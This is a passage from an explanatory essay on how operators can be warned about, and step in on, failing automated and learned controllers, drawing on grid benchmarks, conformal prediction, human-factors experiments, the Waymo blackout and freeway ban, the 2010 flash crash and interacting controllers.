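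The benchmark's score, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe it, covers operating costs and renewable energy but not warnings. So the best recent evidence on performance doesn't show whether operators could have been warned of the controller's 19 failures. The controller failed about once every 11 simulated weeks. An alarm system that used the whole 2021 attention budget would send around 115 alarms for each failure.

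Those failures may be hard to forecast. Krame Kadurha and colleagues trained models to predict whether the grid would still be running about 3 to 17 hours after losing a line. Given two possible actions in the same situation, one that kept the grid running and one that didn't, the models ranked the right one higher only 57–61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But the team tested only fairly simple models, and telling a dangerous day from a safe one may be easier than telling two actions apart.

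An alarm also needs to track whatever the controller has not already learned to manage, and its designers may discover what that is only by studying failures. Some practice runs failed because the generators could not adjust their output as the controller required. At the end of these runs, the generators could typically reduce output by only 79 megawatts, compared with 151 in completed runs, while the heaviest line loading showed no such difference. Both alarm rules from 2021 checked only for overloaded lines, so they would probably have missed this problem.

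### Warnings about the forecast itself

An alarm that simulates the loss of every important power line needs many calculations. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) describes a competition to replace the standard power-flow equations with trained models, in the hope of making such calculations several orders of magnitude faster. Operators could then check many more possible failures in the same few minutes.

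A trained model can be badly wrong when conditions change. *SafePowerGraph* (2026) tested neural networks that predict the state of a power grid, on grids with 9 to 13,659 connection points. Changes in energy prices caused the most trouble. They multiplied one kind of error, in the reactive power at the point that balances the calculation, by up to 100,000. An operator watching for storms and broken lines might not see a price change as a reason to distrust the model. Software that relies on such predictions therefore needs a way to detect when they are unreliable.

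One way is to measure how much several trained networks disagree (their *ensemble spread*), as the filter on the cooling controller did. That filter could not detect an error that all its networks shared. Ensemble spread also mostly reflects uncertainty left by the training data and doesn't measure chance. If a line has a 4% probability of failing in the next hour, ten well-trained networks will all estimate the risk at about 4%, so their spread will be close to zero even though nobody can tell whether the line will fail. Ensemble spread would therefore have given little warning of the random attacks that the controllers failed to handle in 2021.

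*Out-of-distribution detection* checks the inputs instead. It compares current conditions with the training data and raises a flag if they look too different. Checking each measurement against its own past range is a start, but it misses unusual combinations. A common remedy is the *Mahalanobis distance*, *D*, defined by

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where *x* is the list of current measurements, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary and how closely they move together.

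Two neighbouring lines might each have an average loading of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. If both rise to 75%, *D* is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one rises to 75% and the other drops to 45%, *D* is 6.7, even though each is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. The lines almost never move apart like this, so something has probably changed, such as a connection or a sensor.

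The operator still has to choose a threshold. If readings arrive every five minutes and the software flags the strangest 1% of ordinary ones, it will raise about three flags a day, twice what the 2021 attention budget would restore. A flagged reading is unusual but not necessarily dangerous. In the part of the Dutch grid where solar parks have multiplied, a detector trained on earlier years might flag every sunny afternoon, including those when the controller works well. It would also miss a change that no sensor picks up, such as mineral scale building up in a heat exchanger before it affects the readings. A model can fail on familiar inputs too, if it never learned them properly.

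### Intervals with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around a forecast and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. It works with any model, including one that nobody understands. Engineers take *n* past cases that the model did not train on, record the size of each forecast error, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, they pick the error at position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, and extend the range by that amount above and below each new forecast.

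Suppose a model forecasts a line's loading half an hour ahead, and its errors in 19 past cases, in percentage points, were:

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.4, 5.1, 7.6

The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the eighteenth error is 5.1 percentage points. If the model forecasts a loading of 93%, the interval runs from 87.9% to 98.1%. The whole interval is below the line's limit, so the software sends no alarm. If the forecast is 96%, the interval reaches 101.1%, and the software sends an alarm.

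If the new case is no different in kind from the 19 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The interval contains the true value if the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds even for a poor model, but its larger errors make its intervals wider.

The 90% figure depends on the new case being no different in kind from the old ones. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose new solar parks make the flows harder to forecast and every error doubles. The software would still add and subtract 5.1 points. Only 12 of the 19 errors above would still be within 5.1 after doubling, so the interval would contain the true loading about 63% of the time, while the display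 would still give 90%.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all conditions. An interval could contain the true value 95% of the time in ordinary weather but only 45% of the time in storms. If storms make up a tenth of all cases, the average is still 90%. Engineers can calibrate the intervals separately for storms, but they need data from enough past storms. Readings taken five minutes apart are not exchangeable either, because neighbouring ones are so alike.

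The same reasoning can set the threshold for a failure alarm. Suppose a model gives each situation a risk score, and engineers have the scores from shortly before each of *n* past failures. If they set the alarm at the lowest of these scores, the probability that it will sound before the next failure is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), provided that failure is like the others. Eight failures, as many as the 2021 winner had, would give 89%. Reaching 99% would require 99 failures, and a reliable controller produces very few. The guarantee also puts no limit on the number of false alarms.

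Engineers can at least watch for a broken guarantee by counting misses. In 100 independent forecasts with 90% intervals, about 10 true values should fall outside the intervals. Twenty or more would do so by chance only about once in 500 times, so the engineers should then suspect a shift. *Adaptive conformal prediction* adjusts the intervals automatically. If the target is 10% misses, the software might lower its permitted miss rate by 0.9 percentage points after each miss, which widens the next interval, and raise it by 0.1 points after each success. Over a long run, this brings the share of misses close to 10% even when conditions change. The method works well for line loadings because the software receives the true value half an hour later and most misses do no harm. With blackouts, operators would have to go through several without warning before the method made the alarm more sensitive.

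## Can an operator notice a failing controller and step in in time?

As in the chiller example, a warning helps only if the operator can notice the fault, diagnose it and act, and the plant can respond, in less than *T*, the time before damage begins. Between diagnosing and acting, the operator must also decide what to do, and can choose the wrong remedy even after a correct diagnosis. Chemical plant operators and drivers have difficulty at different steps.

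### A slow failure and a fast one

Ung (2025), in *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management*, had chemical engineering students run a simulated chemical plant with a tool that diagnosed faults for them. In one scenario, a change in the mix of raw materials set off 15 alarms over 487 seconds. On average, the students acted 64 seconds after the first alarm when the tool's diagnosis was correct and 141 seconds after it when the diagnosis was wrong. If damage began at the last alarm, the plant would have 423 seconds left to respond in the first case and 346 in the second. A plant that needs five minutes to respond would recover in either case if the students had chosen the right action, but most of those given the wrong diagnosis had not.

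In a fast failure, the software steering a car might let it drift sideways at 0.6 metres per second when its wheels are 0.9 metres from the edge of the lane, so *T* is 1.5 seconds. A driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel might need 0.5 seconds to notice, 0.3 to understand and decide, and 0.2 to turn the wheel, and the car might take another 0.4 to respond. The total is 1.4 seconds, which is just in time. If the driver needs an extra second to look up from a phone, the car will be about half a metre over the line by the time it responds.

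The students in the plant had minutes to spare, and a correct diagnosis mattered far more than a quick one. The driver has almost no time to diagnose anything, so designers could help more by limiting how fast the software can move the car sideways. With a limit of 0.3 metres per second, *T* doubles to three seconds, and even the driver with the phone has enough time to step in.

Average reaction times can hide how slow some people are. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control when the car prompted them, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car that allowed only 4.6 seconds would have given half of the drivers too little time, even when they had not been reading.

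### What happens to people who only watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people struggle to take over from automation, though it was written about automation that did not learn. A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over if it fails. Taking over needs more skill than routine work, because something unusual has gone wrong. But operators learn to understand a plant by running it and seeing the results, and now the automation runs it. They also need time to work out what state the plant is in.

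Bainbridge cites evidence that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of these double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. A 2020 blog post with the same title as Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of automation*, suggests considering this evidence before relying on a human driver to take over a self-driving car in an emergency.

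When automation fails, people who have only been watching respond more slowly or less well than people who have been doing the task. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. The watchers may have lost manual skill, and they often have less *situation awareness*, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared ten ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. In normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions. But when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Letting the computer choose among the options lowered people's workload and raised their awareness of the situation, but improved performance only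 slightly. These results give some support for having software recommend a setpoint and a person enter it, though few operators would want to enter one every five minutes for a whole shift.

An operator who is paying attention can still misunderstand the automation. In an *automation surprise*, the software does something the person did not expect, often because it is not in the mode they thought it was in. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation Surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported an average of about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases examined put the aircraft into an undesired state. The survey covered routine flights, so it is reassuring about how often surprises do harm. But autopilots follow written rules, and pilots train on them for years. Operators might be surprised more often by a controller that its developers retrain every day, as in the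 cooling trials in two buildings.

### Following a wrong diagnosis

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what software recommends even when other evidence contradicts it. Ung's experiment tested it during *alarm floods*, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. The usual threshold is more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

Twenty students each handled two alarm floods, one with a correct diagnosis on the screen and one with a wrong diagnosis. The screen showed possible faults with a confidence level for each, and updated them as more alarms came in. The students believed an AI produced the diagnoses, but a researcher was operating the tool, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice and not how often a real AI would be wrong. Ung had warned the students that the AI could make mistakes, and they could have found the right answer from the alarms and measurements.

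In the floods with a wrong diagnosis, 85% of the students followed it. They took more than twice as long to act in both scenarios (174 seconds instead of 68 in the second) and said afterwards that they trusted the tool less. They seem to have hesitated and then followed the diagnosis anyway. Asking operators whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to predict whether they will overrule it.

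A correct diagnosis did not guarantee the right action either. Ung reports that the odds of a correct action were 6.93 times as high with a correct diagnosis as with a wrong one. That ratio is consistent with 11 of 20 students acting correctly when given the right diagnosis and 3 of 20 when given the wrong one. If those are the counts, nine students saw the right diagnosis and still took the wrong action. The tool named the fault but deliberately left the remedy to the student, so these students probably failed at deciding what to do.

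We can use these figures to estimate how accurate such a tool has to be. If it is right in a share *r* of floods, the chance of a correct action is

0.55*r* + 0.15(1 − *r*) = 0.15 + 0.40*r*

If students without the tool would act correctly 45% of the time, the tool improves on that only when it is right in more than 75% of floods. The 45% is a guess, because this experiment did not test students without the tool. Experienced operators might also reject more of the wrong diagnoses than students did. A tool's overall accuracy may overstate its value, since the tool is likely to be wrong most often about unusual faults, which operators have the least experience with and so are least able to check.

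### When automation helps

Ung had already compared having the tool with having no tool in an experiment with 20 participants, where the tool was always correct. The tool improved situation awareness and reduced workload in the harder flood, where the alarms showed the side effects of the fault and not its cause. It brought no significant benefit in the easier flood, where the first alarms pointed to the cause.

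Experienced operators can benefit as well. Ung describes a study of eleven qualified operators on a simulated ethylene plant, in which better alarm management combined with AI-based automation reduced both their workload and the material they lost during abnormal conditions. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues on nuclear plant procedures, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students.

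This evidence is compatible with Bainbridge's argument because it comes mostly from automation that was working. A tool could help an operator on most days and still leave them worse off when it fails. Whether the tool is worthwhile overall depends on how often it fails and how much damage the failures cause.

### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the more detailed tests of AI advice in a control room. The researchers divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had a system that prioritized important alarms, the third also had its procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. The effect of the AI adviser is therefore the difference between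 the third and fourth groups.

The adviser used a probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, to identify the fault and show the relevant step of the procedure. If the step needed a number, such as a valve setting, a reinforcement-learning policy proposed one. The screen displayed that number only if it was within the range the probabilistic model recommended. Otherwise, the participant saw only the range.

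Everyone faced three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. The backup started slowly, so the participant also had to slow a pump to keep the pressure up.
- In the hardest, a cooling fault set off an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, and the participant had to stop the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute.

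*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the groups using data from 87 of the participants. In the two easier scenarios, people with the AI reacted sooner, restored the pressure faster and had fewer alarms. But nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario, with or without the AI. In the second, the AI group did not fail significantly less often, but its failures did less damage to the plant. In the flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The AI therefore helped most clearly in the scenarios where people already had time to spare.

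The 2025 paper also estimates each group's chance of success in the flood with two statistical models, which rank the groups differently:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

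The logistic regression has a single coefficient for group, which suggests that it treats the groups as the numbers 1 to 4. Such a model tends to produce a steady rise or fall from one group to the next, so the AI group's first place may be partly an artefact. When failures with and without the AI were compared directly, they did not differ significantly in the flood (p = 0.176).

Alarm prioritisation has better support. The second group failed less often in the flood than the first (p = 0.034), even though both groups had about the same number of alarms. The researchers made 31 comparisons between the two groups, so one or two would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. This is still the most promising result for the flood, and the prioritisation required no AI.

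Abbas and colleagues analysed 47 participants, comparing those who had the AI with those who had the same screens without it. (The reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.) Averaged over the scenarios, the AI group recovered faster, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. In the flood, the AI group's accuracy fell and its workload rose. The policy's recommended cooling temperature kept swinging up and down, so operators following it by hand had to make constant, abrupt changes while dealing with the other alarms.

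Abbas and colleagues say that when the software's advice becomes too hard to follow, either the software can act by itself or the operator can handle the problem without it. Letting the software act would remove the delay of waiting for a person to carry out its advice, but it would also remove the person's chance to reject bad advice, though Ung's students seldom rejected it anyway. Engineers would first need a safeguard that works without the operator, such as a verified backup controller.

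Physical measurements give some support to the finding of lower workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) found that the pupils of participants with the AI were 5–9% smaller during critical alarms, after adjusting for their size beforehand. Smaller pupils can indicate less mental effort, but pupils also respond to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screens. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly.

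### Why the papers disagree about awareness

Abbas and colleagues say in their opening summary that the AI increased situation awareness, but in their results the group with the AI had lower awareness scores. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) studied the same adviser in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* and also warn that awareness may decrease as operators come to depend on its guidance.

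Part of the disagreement probably comes from mixing two comparisons. Among people who had the AI, those who accepted its suggestions more often scored higher on one of the awareness measures, but the AI group as a whole scored lower than people who didn't have it. Participants who understood the plant well may have found the advice easier to follow, so following it may not have caused their awareness.

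The comparison between groups is also flawed. The researchers asked people without the AI about the state of the plant at set times, especially the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but asked people with the AI right after specific actions. A person who has just adjusted a valve may have that part of the plant fresh in mind, or may have stopped looking at everything else. We therefore can't separate the AI's effect on the scores from the effect of the timing. The scores also depend partly on people's ratings of their own awareness, and someone who has missed a problem may not know it.

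Ung's method avoids both difficulties. The simulator paused at the same three stages for everyone, the screens went blank, and Ung compared the participants' answers with the actual state of the plant. Advice can apparently improve or distort a person's understanding of the plant, depending on whether it is correct. Awareness was higher with a correct tool than with none, at least in the harder flood, and lower with a wrong diagnosis than with a correct one.

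### Predicting whether the operator will cope

If software could tell that an operator was about to fail, it could call a colleague or switch to a fallback in time. Amazu and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version that uses only records a real control room could keep, such as the number of alarms, the screens the operator opened and the response time. Their better model correctly classified 89.5% of the outcomes as success or failure. The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, and the time to the first control action had no predictive value.

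The model adds less than this figure suggests. About 72% of the outcomes were successes, so always predicting success would be right about 72% of the time. By the paper's estimates, predicting failure in every flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82% of the time. The model also missed about 22% of the failures. It used totals for the whole scenario, which are available only after the scenario ends, so a high alarm count may be a result of failure as much as a warning of it.

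Abbas and colleagues used data from every second of the flood instead. Their model sorts each moment into one of three hidden states, one of which appeared only in the records of people who went on to fail. They report 95.8% accuracy and say that this state often appeared well before the failure. But they identified the failure state by looking at who had failed, so a test on new people would be more convincing. The study also had fewer than 50 participants, so each additional error would lower the accuracy by at least two percentage points.

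### Tables of time and error

Nuclear engineers have long put numbers on the ability to intervene without watching each operator. A handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983 relates the time available after a clear warning to the chance that a control-room team fails to diagnose the event:

| Time available | Chance of failed diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain |
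| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |

The table shows how much a bigger tank would help the operator of a chiller plant. If the tank holds enough cold water for 20 minutes, the operator needs one minute to act, and the chillers need ten to respond, nine minutes remain for diagnosis. The operator then fails a little more than one time in ten. With a tank twice the size, 29 minutes remain, and the chance of failure falls to just over one in a thousand, even with the same operator and alarms.

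These numbers come mainly from expert judgement, and the handbook allows for an error of a factor of ten or more in either direction. They describe trained teams in nuclear plants with automation that did not learn. For a second abnormal event close to the first, the handbook adds ten minutes to most of its times, so a team with only ten minutes should expect to fail. A learned controller that fails during an equipment fault might count as a second event.

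A later method, SPAR-H, starts with a 1% chance of failed diagnosis and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, training and available time. If the time is barely adequate, the chance rises to 10%. In a 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues object that such methods need several steps and expert assessment, and that analysts apply them before or after an event rather than during it. The methods are therefore more useful for design decisions, such as how large a tank to build, than for helping the operator on shift.

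### Limits on alarm rates

An operator must notice a failure before stepping in, and alarm limits measure whether they have a reasonable chance of noticing it. The industrial standard ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most they can manage over a long period. It recommends that alarm floods take up less than 1% of the time.

At ten alarms in ten minutes, an operator has one minute for each. Ung's students needed slightly longer than that to respond to a single fault, even with the correct diagnosis. Real alarm floods can be much faster. At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where the automation did not learn, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion, or 25 a minute.

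These alarm rates are the easiest of the measures to obtain, because a plant can calculate them from its own records. However, they don't measure how useful the alarms are to the operator. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with prioritised alarms did better during the alarm flood than people without them, although both groups received about the same number of alarms. A plant could also meet the limit by switching alarms off, but its operators could then get no warning of a serious fault.

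### Counting the drivers who avoid harm

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, classifies faults by the share of drivers who would avoid harm if the fault occurred. A fault is in class C1 if at least 99% would, C2 if at least 90% would, and C3 if fewer than 90% would. Class C0 is for faults that are controllable in general. Engineers combine this class with how severe the harm could be and how often the situation arises to decide how strict the safety requirements must be.

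They can test the share by creating the fault in a simulator or on a track. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests is only approximate for small groups, so it is better to solve the exact equation, where *c* is the lowest chance of avoiding harm that *n* successes in a row leave plausible at 95% confidence:

*cⁿ* = 0.05

With 20 drivers, *c* is 0.861. So if all 20 avoid harm, the engineers can conclude only that at least about 86% of drivers would. They would need 29 drivers without a failure to show at least 90%, and 299 to show at least 99%. If one of the 20 fails, the lower bound drops to about 78%.

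The standard accepts 20 successful drivers as suitable evidence for C2, even though that result is not enough to show the 90% in C2's definition. It also acknowledges that a test for C1 might not be feasible because it would need so many people. In practice, engineers have to support a claim of 99% partly with judgement, as they do with claims of very low failure rates in software.

Such a test would be even harder to run in a grid control room, which may have only a dozen or so operators. Testing each of them 25 times would not produce 300 independent results, because after the first surprise they would expect another. People who know they are being tested are also more alert than someone two hours into a quiet shift. A fairer trial would hide the fault in a long, uneventful session, but then each of the 299 trials would take much longer.

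## What happens when many automated systems need help at once?

The drivers and students in these experiments each dealt with one failing system. A company with hundreds of vehicles shares a small staff among them, assuming that only a few will need help at any moment. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many of Waymo's driverless taxis to send requests for help at the same time.

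### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for the answer. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the fire. But the requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars stopped in streets that were already congested.

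Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

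According to the filing, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of just under two stops per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which can't be right because only 829 were in the area.

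The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing in March 2026 lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, and at least three that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The company's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the line 31 times in all, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

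Waymo blames the scale of the outage and a confirmation rule it adopted "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was small. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. The timeline Waymo filed a month later supports him on this point, since the company suspended service almost an hour after the surge.

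His distinction between software and management is harder to make, because the confirmation rule is part of the software and also determines how much work the staff have. Waymo says the rule had worked well in smaller outages, which may be why nobody changed it as the fleet grew.

### How a queue overflows

Success in small outages is a poor guide to a large one, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has 500 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes one minute to answer. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours. The resulting 250 requests an hour keep about four of the 20 people busy. If the cars send their requests independently, the chance that a new request finds everyone busy is less than one in ten million. A manager who sees these records might well decide to reduce the staff.

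Now a blackout raises the rate to ten requests an hour for each moving car. At first the cars send about 83 requests a minute and the staff answer 20, so the number of stopped cars grows by about 63 a minute. Half the fleet has stopped after six and a half minutes. The queue stops growing only because a stopped car sends no new requests. If *M* cars are still moving, it settles when

10 × *M* = 20 × 60

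which gives *M* = 120. The other 380 cars are standing still, 20 of them with someone answering and 360 waiting. Each request now keeps a car stopped for about 19 minutes instead of one.

The number of stopped cars depends very unevenly on the rate:

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars stopped once the queue settles |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4 |
| 2 | about 17 |
| 3 | about 100 |
| 5 | about 260 |
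| 10 | about 380 |

The service looks healthy at four times the normal request rate, but at six times, a fifth of the fleet is stuck. The limit is about 2.5 requests an hour, and the company can learn almost nothing about what happens above it from its experience below it.

Hiring enough people to clear the queue would be expensive, because the company would need about 72 and four are enough on most days. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 260 cars stopped. The company could also get the rate below 2.5 by letting cars cross more dark signals without asking, or cut the time per answer to 15 seconds. If it can do neither, it has to take 360 of the 500 cars off the road, preferably in the first few minutes, while most of them can still drive to a parking space.

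This calculation assumes that the staff stay equally efficient, but they may not. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so someone may have to free one car before another can move. If such blockages doubled the time per request in the example, only 60 cars would still be moving.

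In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, which is fewer assistants per car than in the example (Waymo, 2026). Outsiders can't repeat the example's calculation for the real fleet because they don't know how often its cars ask for help. Seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about remote assistance in early 2026, but none disclosed how often their remote staff intervene (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

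### What changed afterwards

Waymo's main fix reduces the number of requests. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff notice them sooner. At the city hearing, its representatives said they had improved staffing for large incidents but gave no numbers.

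California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials may also declare a zone off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of being notified. This would have helped the firefighters in December if the cars in the zone could still move.

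These changes deal well with another blackout of the same kind, but an earthquake, Koopman's example, would be harder. It could bring smoke, debris and damaged roads, which the blackout marker doesn't help with, and it could cut the data links. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Smith points out that if all wireless communication failed, the cars could get no remote help, however many people were on duty.

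A fleet can also stop without any emergency around it. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the roads of Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) gives no cause beyond the system failure. AP describes a passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger eventually got out alone. Police reported no injuries. The cars needed staff on the spot, and a company can't send people to a hundred cars as quickly as it can answer messages from them.

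### The freeway ban

The San Francisco cars stopped unnecessarily, but in November 2026 California acted against Waymo because its cars had failed to stop when they should have. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states as well.

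*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and recurring incursions into construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and stressed that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The department has the stronger case. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. When cars share software, three of them entering one closure is closer to one mistake repeated three times than to three separate accidents. The fleet's low rate of injury crashes doesn't settle the matter, because a car can drive through a work zone many times before it hits someone.

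There is no evidence that the changes after the blackout caused the freeway incidents, but the two cases show the limits of adjusting how readily a car requests help. If cars send fewer requests, the queue gets shorter, but more of their mistakes go unchecked. Even if cars are set to send requests very often, a car won't send one when its software doesn't flag a scene as uncertain.

### Controllers that disturb one another

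Robotaxis from one company run the same software for the same purpose, but separate controllers with different purposes can work against one another, as the chiller and ventilation controllers did when their combined actions wasted power.

Mobile network operators, for example, can run control programs from several suppliers side by side. One program might balance the load by moving phones from busy cells to quiet ones, while another tries to prevent calls from dropping as phones move between cells. Both can do this by changing the same setting, which is how much stronger a neighbouring cell's signal must be before that cell takes over a phone. Suppose the load balancer's target is 2 decibels and the other program's is 6. If they take turns moving the setting halfway to their own targets, it ends up swinging between about 3.3 and 4.7 decibels indefinitely, and some phones may switch back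 and forth between cells as it does.

Controllers that agree on the target can do worse. Suppose that each one, at every step, removes half of the error it measures. If *k* of them act at the same time without knowing about one another, the error after each step is

(1 − *k*/2) × the error before

If each controller corrects for half the error it measures at every step, one controller halves the error and two remove it. With four, the error changes sign at every step and never shrinks, and with five it grows by half each time. Each of the five would pass a test on its own, but together they raise the gain beyond the system's margin for stability.

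A controller trained while another is running learns to treat the other's behaviour as part of the system it controls. If engineers then retrain the second controller, the first one's inputs no longer match its training data (a distribution shift), even though nothing physical has changed.

The standard remedy is to let only one controller change each quantity, or to send all changes through a coordinator. Ordinary software needs this too. Amazon's large cloud outage in October 2025 began when two copies of a program updated the same address records. But a coordinator that looks for shared quantities would miss the chiller and ventilation controllers, because they change different quantities.

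### The flash crash

The best-known failure of this type happened in US financial markets on May 6, 2010. It involved older automation, and the official explanation does not rely on machine learning. The two market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

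The rule assumes that high volume means many willing buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program counted these trades as volume. If trading rises from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts keep changing hands, a 9% rule raises sales from 900 to 2,700 a minute, even though there are no new buyers.

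The main share indices, already down for the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The exchange that hosted the futures disputed that this one order was to blame, since it made up a small share of the day's trading. Whatever the cause, anyone who runs fast automation can learn from how the crash stopped. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to recover. The safeguard worked faster than any person could have, and nobody had to diagnose the problem first. Few plants can copy it directly, because a power grid, unlike a market, can't stop for five seconds.

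### A file that was too large

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had a serious outage on November 18, 2025, that involved machine learning but not a bad decision by a model. According to the company, one of its models estimates whether a website visitor is a person or a program. The model requires a list of *features*, the properties of each request that it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare produces a new list every five minutes and sends it to all its machines.

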